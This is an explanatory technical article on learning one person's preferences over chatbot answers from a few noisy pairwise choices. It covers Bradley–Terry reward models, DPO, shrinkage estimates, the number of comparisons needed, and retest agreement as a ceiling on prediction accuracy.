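# Learning one person's preferences from few and noisy choices

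## What it means to learn one person's preferences from choices

Developers of chat assistants train them partly on human choices. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better, and the developers adjust the language model so that it writes more answers like the ones people pick. Developers usually pool the choices of many people, and everybody gets the same assistant. Personalised preference learning instead tries to use one person's choices to predict which answers that person will like, and then to produce them.

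Suppose a person compares twenty pairs of chatbot answers and picks the longer answer in fourteen of them. A model might infer that she likes detail, but the longer answers may also have been more specific or friendlier. Even someone with no preference about length would pick the longer answer at least fourteen times in about one of every seventeen such sets. Her choices reflect a mix of her own preferences, preferences that nearly everyone shares, and chance.

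Each entry in that record is a preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and which one she chose. A reward model gives a response a score meant to predict how much people like it. A pooled model learns from everyone's preference pairs and has no part specific to a person, while a per-user model has some part fitted to one person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write the pooled reward model as r(x, y), for prompt x and response y, and the per-user one as r(x, y, u), for user u. The simplest per-user model is a separate reward model trained only on one person's pairs. In theory, no other model beats it if the person has supplied enough pairs. Twenty pairs are rarely enough, so most methods also draw on other people's data.

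### What a choice reveals

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward for the person choosing, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the person chooses A with a probability of 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Under the model, people therefore sometimes contradict themselves, mostly when two answers have similar rewards.

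To fit a reward model, researchers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They maximise the log-likelihood, which adds up one term for every preference pair, with $y_w$ for the response the person chose and $y_l$ for the other:

$$\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

A pair on which the model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.73 contributes −0.31 to the log-likelihood. Had the person chosen the other response, the pair would have contributed −1.31. The more confident the model is in the wrong response, the larger the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their reward model this way at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on people's choices between summaries.

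The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, which limits what we can learn from choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rewards of 100 and 50, which fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that adding to the rewards any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. So we cannot tell from the woman's twenty choices whether she liked both answers to a question or disliked both, or whether she was happier with the answers about cooking than with those about grief.

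The size of the gap in value between two options can be inferred only from how reliably a person chooses between them. If her choices all happen to favour the same option, the likelihood keeps rising however large the fitted gap becomes, so the fit needs a constraint such as shrinkage, which pulls a person's estimate towards the population average. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues also found that their per-user rewards differed vastly in scale between users, which hampered later training. They replaced the raw reward with a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data.

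Choices also can't reveal a taste if the options in each pair don't differ on it. When people write to a chatbot about a loss, some want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If the language model never writes the religious reply, no comparison can show who wanted it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that, across 21 language models, a set of four answers sampled in the ordinary way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models fine-tuned towards a given value on ordinary answers did little better than chance against the original model, while those fine-tuned on the varied answers won around 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results in that test, so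 it shows what can be learned from the pairs but not how consistently real people choose.

Pooling choices from different people also hides individual preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones, each with a reward gap of 2, so that everyone picks their preferred kind 88% of the time. Long answers then win 65% of comparisons overall, and a pooled model fits a gap of 0.63 in their favour. This gap is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority. The usual measure of a model is held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in fitting for which the model picks the response the person chose. Here it would be 88% for people who prefer long answers and 12% for the others. If the population were evenly split, the fitted gap would be zero and the pooled model could only guess.

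Poddar and colleagues deliberately created an even split by simulating two users, one who always picks the more helpful answer and one who always picks the more honest one, and removing the pairs on which both agreed. A pooled Bradley–Terry model then reached an accuracy of 49.8%. Real users seldom have such opposed tastes. They also ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. This test removes that information.

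*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared these rankings with the one based on everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Part of the difference between these figures must come from the scoring method, and rankings based on one person's few votes would vary widely even if everyone had the same taste. The low correlation is a reason to look for individual preferences, but a weak measure of how strong they are.

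### From scores to answers

A reward model only scores text. To change what a person reads, it has to steer a language model, and one way to do that is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards answers with higher scores. Unchecked, this drifts towards text unlike anything the reward model has seen, where its scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

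$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Human labelers preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Repeating this training for each person would mean storing a separate model for every user, or at least a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays frozen. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, consider both impractical.

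Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the same objective, reward minus penalty, whose best solution has an exact form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains, with s(y) standing for β log(π/π_ref) at the response y, is a loss that trains the language model directly on preference pairs:

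$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the corrections are largest where the model had the order most wrong. DPO becomes personal when the language model receives an input that represents the user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a pooled version and a per-user version on the same data. In the per-user version, ten learned vectors for each person precede the prompt, and the loss combines two DPO terms, one with the person's own vectors and one with generic vectors. The generic vectors are used for people who arrive after training.

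Reranking does not change the language model. The model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the person sees only the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with between 8 and 512 candidate summaries. The output stays fairly close to the original model's. Picking the best of 64 gave a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind the penalty above, of 3.2, compared with 14 to 18 for their final reinforcement-learning runs. Reranking is attractive for personalisation because everybody can share one language model and only the scorer differs. However, it requires computing many answers for each one shown.

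### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can use stored choices to test whether a reward model predicts what a person chooses. Testing whether the person likes the new answers a steered model writes would require asking them, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the person is no longer available to ask. This limitation and the cost of recruiting people explain why so much of the field relies on simulated users.

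The studies discussed here use PRISM more often than any other dataset from real people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Each participant wrote prompts, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated answers from up to four language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at every later turn. The slider captures how strongly people feel, which a choice alone does not, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more effort to use and adds its own noise. Researchers turn the ratings into preference pairs by comparing scores.

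PRISM-X brought 530 of those people back in September 2025. They talked with four models, one of them fine-tuned on their own ratings from two years before, without knowing which was which. This answers the objection about the absent person. In a parallel simulation, GPT-4o played each participant.

Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset from paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose the best of four answers. In the opening turn, three of the four answers were generated by prompting for diverse values. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so their preferences can be compared on the same material. In PRISM, everyone wrote their own prompts, so taste is harder to separate from topic.

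In the Reddit TL;DR dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The dataset has thousands of pairs per person, but it is poorly suited to studying personal taste because the researchers trained the labelers to agree with them, gave them feedback on disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. Dong and colleagues found that a majority vote matched the choices of each of the five most active labelers 81 to 87% of the time.

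Simulated users come in several kinds:

- In PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues paired 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each and scored them all with ten existing reward models. A user is a random set of weights on those ten scores. They do not claim that such users closely resemble people.
- P-SOUPS comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*. GPT-4 chose between answers according to one of six instructions, which form three opposed pairs, such as concise against very informative.
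- UltraFeedback-P is the source of the helpful and honest users above. Poddar and colleagues built it from a public dataset that scores answers on four attributes, with one attribute per user.

| Dataset | Who chose | Users | Data per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people | 1,500 | Median of 19 rated sets of answers |
| PRISM-X | Real people, returning from PRISM | 530 | About 16 conversations and 128 judgements |
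| Community Alignment | Real people | 3,603 | Median of 67 choices among four answers |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real people, trained as labelers | 40 with at least 50 pairs | About 4,000 pairs on average |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixes of reward models | Any number | 45 or 9 pairs in the tests of Bose and colleagues |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 following an instruction | 6 | About 53,000 pairs in all |
| UltraFeedback-P | Scores on a single attribute | 2 or 4 | 2 to 8 pairs to identify a user |

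The number of comparisons per person in PRISM depends on how researchers prepare the data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) split every rated set into all its possible pairs, then dropped near-ties and prompts with little room for personal taste. This left a median of 22 pairs per person for 723 people. Bose and colleagues held back half of each person's conversations for testing and trained on fewer than four examples per person. Such choices may affect the results. Bose and colleagues report a clear gain from per-user weights on PRISM, while *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain there or on Community Alignment.

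### Few answers, noise and change

The first difficulty is that each person provides few choices, usually 5 to 15 pairs according to Ryan and colleagues, and each pair shows which answer the person preferred but not why. The woman with twenty pairs may have liked what an answer said or only how it said it. A flexible model can fit her twenty choices in many ways that lead to different predictions about the twenty-first.

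Her choices are also noisy, meaning she might choose differently if shown the same pair again. Dong and colleagues note that the simulated users in PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent by construction. Results on these users therefore don't test whether a method can handle noise, which is one of the main obstacles.

People's preferences also change over time. Stiennon and colleagues kept repeating one type of comparison to check for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in their labelers' standards. They saw little drift, but their labelers, unlike a private user, were trained and had written instructions.

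Addressing one of these difficulties can make another worse, because there are so few answers to learn from. Asking the woman to repeat a comparison measures how noisy her choices are, but uses a question that could have covered something new. Discarding her older choices lets a model track changes in her preferences, but leaves it with fewer than twenty choices.

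## How many comparisons one person's model needs

The number of comparisons needed depends on how much each one reveals and how much there is to learn. Suppose K features describe every response, such as its length, warmth, formality and caution, and a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of them. Learning her preferences then means estimating the vector w of her K weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she chooses response A over response B with probability p = σ(wᵀΔ), where Δ is A's features minus B's.

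Let y be 1 if she chooses A and 0 if she chooses B. When the weights change slightly, the log-likelihood of her choice changes at the rate (y − p)Δ. Fisher information is the average of this rate times its own transpose, and it measures how well a choice separates one set of weights from another close by. The variance of y is p(1 − p), so one comparison carries

$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

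A comparison reaches the limit of a quarter when she is equally likely to choose either response. It reaches 79% of that limit at a reward gap of 1, and only 18% at a gap of 3. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this formula to select pairs for annotators. They compare a pair with a large gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player. The other factor, ΔΔᵀ, is zero for any feature on which the two responses don't differ.

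Information from independent comparisons adds up. Suppose the feature differences are uncorrelated and scaled to variance 1, so that ΔΔᵀ averages to the identity matrix. With p near 1/2, n random comparisons then give about n/4 units of information about each weight. The variance of an estimate is roughly the inverse of the information, so each estimated weight has a variance of about 4/n, and the total squared error over all K weights is about 4K/n.

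For the woman with twenty pairs, the variance is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.45. She picked the longer answer fourteen times. If length were the only feature and every pair contained a longer and a shorter answer, the best-fitting weight would be the logarithm of 14/6, or 0.85. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.7, so she could be indifferent to length or strongly prefer longer answers.

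### When a person's own data beat the average

A developer could ignore a person's choices and model her preferences with the population's average weights. If the average is taken over enough other people, it has almost no sampling error. Its error for her is the squared distance between her weights and the average, which stays the same however many comparisons she makes.

Say this distance is 0.36. Because the feature differences have a variance of 1, this is also the mean squared error in the reward gaps that the average predicts for her. A typical gap is off by 0.6, enough to turn even odds into 65%. An estimate from her data alone does better once 4K/n falls below 0.36:

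$$n > \frac{4K}{0.36} \approx 11K$$

A model of one person's preferences needs about 44 comparisons if it has four features and about 45,500 if it has 4,096. A language model the size of Llama 3 8B passes 4,096 features to its final layer. The median participant in PRISM has 22 pairs after the filtering by Ryan and colleagues, which is too few even for the four-feature model.

The second figure depends on the total distance staying at 0.36 as the number of features grows. That is reasonable if most of the 4,096 features have little to do with individual taste. If every added feature brought an equally large personal difference, the total distance would grow in proportion to K, and the break-even point would stay at 44. The break-even point depends on the average squared difference per feature, so a model with a few features on which people really disagree needs far fewer comparisons to break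 even than one with thousands on which they mostly agree.

Several other assumptions make these figures optimistic. The calculation assumes p is near 1/2, a common simplification in the design of comparison experiments. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes that, under indifference, the Bradley–Terry information matrix is the same as that of an ordinary linear model. But people with definite tastes are not indifferent, and if the feature differences follow a normal distribution and the typical reward gap is 1, the break-even point for four features rises from 44 to about 60.

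The formula 4K/n also holds only when n is much larger than K. With twenty comparisons and twenty features, some set of weights will normally reproduce all her choices, even if she chose by tossing a coin. With ten features, this happens for coin-toss choices half the time. When a perfect fit exists, the fitted weights grow without limit, and the formula no longer describes the error.

The calculation also assumes that we know the right features, that reward is linear in them, that her tastes don't change, and that the Bradley–Terry model accounts for all her inconsistency. Random wrong answers beyond those the model accounts for would increase the number of comparisons needed.

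### Shrinkage

She need not choose between her own estimate and the average. Suppose people's weights follow a normal distribution around the population average, with a variance of 0.09 for each weight. For four features this gives the same expected total distance of 0.36. We then have two sources of information about each of her weights. The population contributes 1/0.09, or about 11 units, and her own choices contribute n/4. Shen and colleagues add a term of the same form to the Fisher information when they assume a normal prior. The best combination weights each source by its information:

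$$\hat{w}_{\text{shrunk}} = \bar{w} + \lambda(\hat{w} - \bar{w}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 4/n} \approx \frac{n}{n+44}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the population average, $\hat{w}$ is the estimate from her own data, and λ is the weight on $\hat{w}$. The population average counts for as much as 44 of her own comparisons, which is also the break-even number. At n = 20, λ is 0.31, and at n = 100 it is 0.69. If the average weight on length is 0.2 and her own estimate is 0.85, the combined estimate at n = 20 is 0.40. The model then predicts that she will choose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 70% in her record and 55% for the average person.

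| Comparisons | Weight on own data | Error of the average | Error of own estimate | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The errors in the table are expected total squared errors for four features. Shrinkage has the lowest error at every number of comparisons. With twenty comparisons it improves on the population average, even though the estimate from her choices alone has more than twice the error of that average. But shrinkage can't make up for having too many features. If the total distance of 0.36 is spread over 4,096 feature weights, shrinkage gives the estimate from twenty comparisons a weight of only 0.0004, so the model in effect treats her as the average person.

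These gains are averages over a population, and people with unusual tastes may get worse estimates. At twenty comparisons, shrinkage worsens the estimate of a weight for anyone whose true weight is more than about two standard deviations from the average, which is about 4% of people for any one weight. More data would help them, but their first few answers don't reliably distinguish them from people whose answers look unusual by chance.

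Market researchers have long worked with similarly little data per person. In a conjoint survey, a respondent chooses between made-up products, say laptops that differ in price, weight and battery life, and usually answers only a dozen or so questions. Hierarchical Bayes, a standard way to estimate each respondent's tastes, treats everyone's weights as draws from a population distribution and estimates its mean and spread together with the individual weights. The prior variance, which we set to 0.09 above, then comes from the data. If people barely differ on a feature, the estimated variance is small, and the model shrinks each person's weight strongly toward the population mean. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) uses a similar method, empirical Bayes, which first estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known.

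An estimate of one person's preferences can shrink towards the average of similar people instead of the average of everyone. *Learning to Infer Unobserved Behaviors* (2023) uses hierarchical Bayes to estimate people's preferences between websites, because most users make too few visits to model separately. Its prior depends on known characteristics of each user, so the estimate for someone with few visits is pulled towards those of similar people. *Preference Construction* (2025) instead starts from a uniform prior over all possible preference models. After a few comparisons the posterior is still close to uniform, so it contains almost no information about the person. With a prior based on the population, a new user's estimate at least starts at the average taste.

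### What sharing across people saves

A model can use other people's data to learn how people perceive the options, as well as what they prefer on average, which leaves less to learn about each person. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) worked out how many comparisons this saves in the ideal point model. In that model, each person has an ideal point in a space of d features and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. The measure of distance is the same for everyone and also has to be learned.

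The saving comes from counting unknowns. The distance measure has d(d + 1)/2 of them and each ideal point has d. With ten features, someone on her own faces 65 unknowns and needs at least 65 measurements, even if she could report exactly how much closer one item is than the other. If 55 people share the distance measure, each needs only 11. Canal and colleagues proved that noisy choices between two items follow the same pattern, up to constants and logarithms. With N users, each needs about

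$$d + \frac{d^2}{N}$$

comparisons. As N grows the second term vanishes, but the first remains, because nobody else's answers reveal where her ideal point is. With 4,096 features and the 1,500 people in PRISM, the count of unknowns comes to about 9,700 per person.

Canal and colleagues also tested the method on 48 real people who had judged pairs of 37 colours, each described by three features. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a shared distance measure predicted held-out choices slightly better than a separate measure for each person. With many more pairs, separate measures did better. A shared measure imposes a common structure that may not quite fit anyone.

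Adding more people can't always make up for having few comparisons from each. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, proved that if each user makes d or fewer comparisons, even infinitely many users reveal nothing about the shared distance measure. Any proposed measure can fit everyone's answers with some choice of ideal points, because each new user adds at least as many unknowns as answers. The result applies to items in general position, meaning roughly that they have no special arrangement. If the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, a handful of comparisons per person is enough to learn the distances within each group, and these can be combined into the full measure. Answers about cooking and answers about grief might form such groups. Wang and colleagues confirmed this only on synthetic data.

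The larger savings come from assuming that people's tastes vary in only a few ways. In recommender systems, *Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that r underlying factors explain every user's score for every item. Each user then needs about r(1 + items/users) comparisons, and no method can do with substantially fewer. For 10,000 users, 1,000 items and five factors, this is between five and six comparisons per user. But the guarantee also contains a squared logarithm, which multiplies the requirement by 87 for these numbers. Such theorems show how the requirement grows but are a poor guide to how many questions to ask. This one also assumes a fixed catalogue of items, whereas a chatbot's answers are nearly always new.

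Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, carry the idea over to language models by treating each person as a mix of K prototypes, so that a person has K weights to learn instead of one per feature. For a new user who makes m comparisons, after N others have trained the shared part on D features, their bound on the excess error has roughly the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

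The second term is the reason to hope that about K comparisons are enough to learn one person's preferences. The first term comes from errors in the prototypes, which a new user can't reduce by answering more questions. The theorem guarantees that this term is small only if N is well above D², which means more than a million people for 1,000 features. That condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so smaller populations may work in practice. In one test, ten comparisons were enough to predict unseen users' choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for seen users. However, these users were simulated, with one group preferring longer summaries and the other shorter ones, which perfectly suits a model with two prototypes.

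*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses adapters made of two small matrices, one shared by all users and one specific to each user. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and rank-8 adapters, the paper's theorem requires about 500 times fewer comparisons per person than fine-tuning the whole matrix, given many users, but the number is still proportional to each person's roughly 33,000 parameters. The theorem also includes a bias term for the part of people's preferences that lies outside the shared directions, and more comparisons don't reduce this error. On real choices by the five most active Reddit TL;DR labelers, the method reached 74.65% accuracy, against 73.25% for the best earlier method.

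### Reward margins and connected comparisons

An error in someone's weights matters only if it changes which response the model ranks higher. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from this observation. A model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in the reward gap is smaller than the true gap, called the margin. After twenty comparisons and shrinkage, the typical error in our example with four features is 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the model orders a pair with a margin of 0.2 correctly about two times in three, and a pair with a margin of 2 nearly always.

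The direction of a gap is much easier to find when the gap is large. This is consistent with the finding that a comparison is most informative when the choice is close to even, because that finding concerns how precisely one can estimate the gap's size. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives a lower bound on the number of answers needed to tell a gap of δ from one of −δ. With at most a 5% chance of error, a gap of 0.3 takes at least 37 answers and a gap of 1 at least 4. The bound also depends on how closely the person attends to the difference. If the difference affects her choices only half as strongly as it would on careful reflection, the minimum for a gap of 0.3 rises to 145.

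A system that only has to pick the best of several answers can tolerate even more error, because errors in the scores do no harm as long as the best answer still ranks first. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) simulated groups of 10, 50 and 100 users who shared part of a reward model. The loss from showing each user the top-scoring answer instead of the best one fell exponentially as the sample size n grew, while squared error in the weights falls only in proportion to 1/n. The simulated rewards had exactly the form that the model assumed, so the loss would probably fall more slowly with real users.

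Besides margins, accuracy depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the responses on which the model will be tested. Comparisons made only within separate groups of answers, such as those about cooking and those about grief, can't place the groups on one scale. In a model with linear features, connectivity is the smallest variance of the feature differences in any direction. If only one pair in ten differs in warmth, and by a single unit, the variance of that difference is 0.1 instead of the 1 assumed earlier for every difference, and she needs ten times as many comparisons to learn the weight on warmth equally well.

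Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors with synthetic rewards on 16 items. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, and the gain was largest when there were few comparisons. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, and not always good when it was high. When margins were very small, choosing pairs to improve connectivity didn't help.

They then trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four existing preference datasets and tested all four models on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model decided which choices were correct. UltraFeedback had the largest margins, and the model trained on it was right 82% of the time. SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and its model came second with 78%. The two safety datasets had larger margins than SHP but were poorly connected to the test prompts, and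 their models reached 74% and 75%. The datasets also differ in subject matter and in how their choices were made, so comparing four of them can't isolate the effect of connectivity. Each model was also trained on choices pooled from many people, and one person's twenty pairs would usually connect far fewer kinds of answer than 10,000 pooled pairs.

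## Noise in one person's answers

People contradict themselves for several reasons, and the Bradley–Terry model covers only one of them.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

Suppose the woman with twenty pairs sees the same two answers on Monday and Thursday, and picks a different one each time. She may be nearly indifferent between them, or she may have skimmed them on one of the days. She may have been in a hurry on Monday and curious on Thursday, so each choice matched what she wanted that day. Or she may tend to pick whichever answer comes first, and the order had changed.

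The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for near-indifference. It predicts that a person contradicts herself on 47% of repeated questions if the reward gap between the two options is 0.5, but on only 9% if the gap is 3.

Inattention causes errors even when one option is much better than the other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate pairs of chatbot answers from PRISM, including one pair in which one answer was plain nonsense. Of the people who read the answers, 9% preferred the nonsense, as did 13% of those who listened. Under Bradley–Terry, choosing a much worse option is almost impossible, so one careless answer can pull the fitted weights well below their true values.

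Context changes the reward itself. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same answer more than once. One gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and later a 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Another scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers conclude that the second person had no real preference to report, but PRISM participants rated up to four replies side by side, so the score may also have depended on the other replies. The 44 cases can't show how common such inconsistency is, because the researchers picked cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points.

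A Bradley–Terry model could account for context if context were one of its inputs. Without that input, if someone strongly prefers one option on Monday and the other on Thursday, the model averages the two and estimates a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues add that models of this family can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

Systematic bias pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time, so the model learns it as if it were taste. In PRISM-X, every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose an opening answer by 1.57, as Kirk and colleagues found. Broukhim and colleagues showed answers one after the other, and people rated the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Position is the easier bias to remove. If the order is random, a model can include a separate term for it:

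$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b\,s)$$

Here s is 1 if A came first and −1 if it came second, and b measures how strongly position affects the person. We can't correct for length this way, because we can't tell from choices alone whether the person enjoys detail or merely takes length as a sign of quality.

### What people do when they choose again

The most direct retest of people's preferences between chatbot answers is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on a profile of the person, and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer "much" better and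 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly" better.

Bradley–Terry predicts a difference in this direction, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The 95% interval for the overall figure is 57% to 77%, even ignoring that only ten people took part. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a disagreement on the repeat, so a forced choice might have given a higher figure.

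Political scientists have run much larger retests. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies in which people chose between two profiles, such as political candidates or housing developments. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. Although only moments had passed, they made the same choice 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across the studies. None of the 9,472 people in the surveys reported noticing a repeat. In another survey, with about a week between the two choices, the choices matched 79.5% of the time. The same respondents were more consistent on ordinary questions about party and policy, which involve no trade-off between profiles, and gave the same answer 87 to 97% of the time.

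Inattention explains little of this, since Clayton and colleagues had already removed people who failed an attention check. Jenke and King (2026) found in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer across 53 surveys, and that better question wording did not reduce the figure. They attribute much of it to randomness in human decisions.

Jenke and King also give three conditions for a valid retest: nothing relevant has changed in between, people don't remember the first question, and those who drop out are no more or less consistent than those who stay. Tastes have little time to change in three days. But people may well remember answers about their own lives, and the ten who came back may have been unusually careful, either of which would raise agreement. The political surveys asked people to choose between two tables of attributes,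 not two chatbot answers, but they are large enough to make 77% a better starting point than 68%.

People's ratings also vary when they rate the same thing again. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people rate the same five film and television trailers five times each, on a scale of one to five stars. Depending on the trailer, 50 to 90% of them changed their rating at least once. Even a recommender that predicted each person's average rating for each trailer would have a root mean square error of 0.73 stars. That figure excludes the 36% of cases in which someone's ratings never varied, and including them would lower it to about 0.58. Jasberg and Sizov applied the variation they measured to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, and estimated a minimum error of 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the winning entry. When two systems are close to the minimum,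 their ranking can change if the same people rate again.

PRISM-X reports a measure similar to retest agreement. In each trial, participants ranked the four models and rated each one on a slider. Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into a second ranking and compared the two. The same model came top in both rankings in 68.8% of trials. The mean Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.57. If there were no ties, the two rankings ordered about 79% of the pairs of models the same way.

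Participants gave both answers in one sitting about the same conversations, so this is not a retest. They could easily keep the answers consistent, and some of the mismatch comes from the difference between ranking and rating. Behaviour matched stated preferences much less closely. The model a participant spoke to first or wrote to most was their stated favourite in only about 30 to 39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

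Testing whether someone's choices are transitive takes less effort than repeating questions. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes this test as a measure of consistency, but notes that it suits forced choices poorly because random answers pass 75% of the time. The test also can't detect bias, since someone who always picks the longer answer passes every time.

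### The highest accuracy a model can reach

A model can't predict the random part of a person's choices, so retest agreement limits its accuracy. Suppose that in a given pair she picks her usual favourite with probability p, which is at least 1/2, independently each time. The best prediction is always the favourite, and it is right with probability p. Two of her answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Let q = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certain choice. Averaged over all pairs, the best possible accuracy and the retest agreement a are

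$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + E[q]}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{1 + E[q^2]}{2}$$

Because q lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least E[q²] and at most the square root of E[q²]. The second equation gives E[q²] = 2a − 1, so

$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Retest agreement of 68% therefore puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. The ceiling is 68% if she is certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and 80% if she picks her favourite four times in five on every pair. If Bradley–Terry holds and her reward gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the ceiling is about 76%.

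| Retest | Time between choices | Agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, all pairs | 3 days | 68.0% | 68–80% |
| The same, "slightly" better | 3 days | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| The same, "much" better | 3 days | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| Clayton and colleagues, eight studies | Moments | 77% | 77–87% |
| Clayton and colleagues, separate survey | About a week | 79.5% | 80–88% |
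| Jenke and King, 53 surveys | Mostly moments | 77.0% | 77–87% |

The political surveys offer some support for the upper limit of each range. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic link between agreement and how complicated the profiles were or how much they differed, so they use a single error rate for all pairs in a study. With a constant error rate, the ceiling equals the upper limit. But two very different candidates can be equally attractive to a voter, so this does not rule out Bradley–Terry, in which agreement depends on how much the voter values each candidate.

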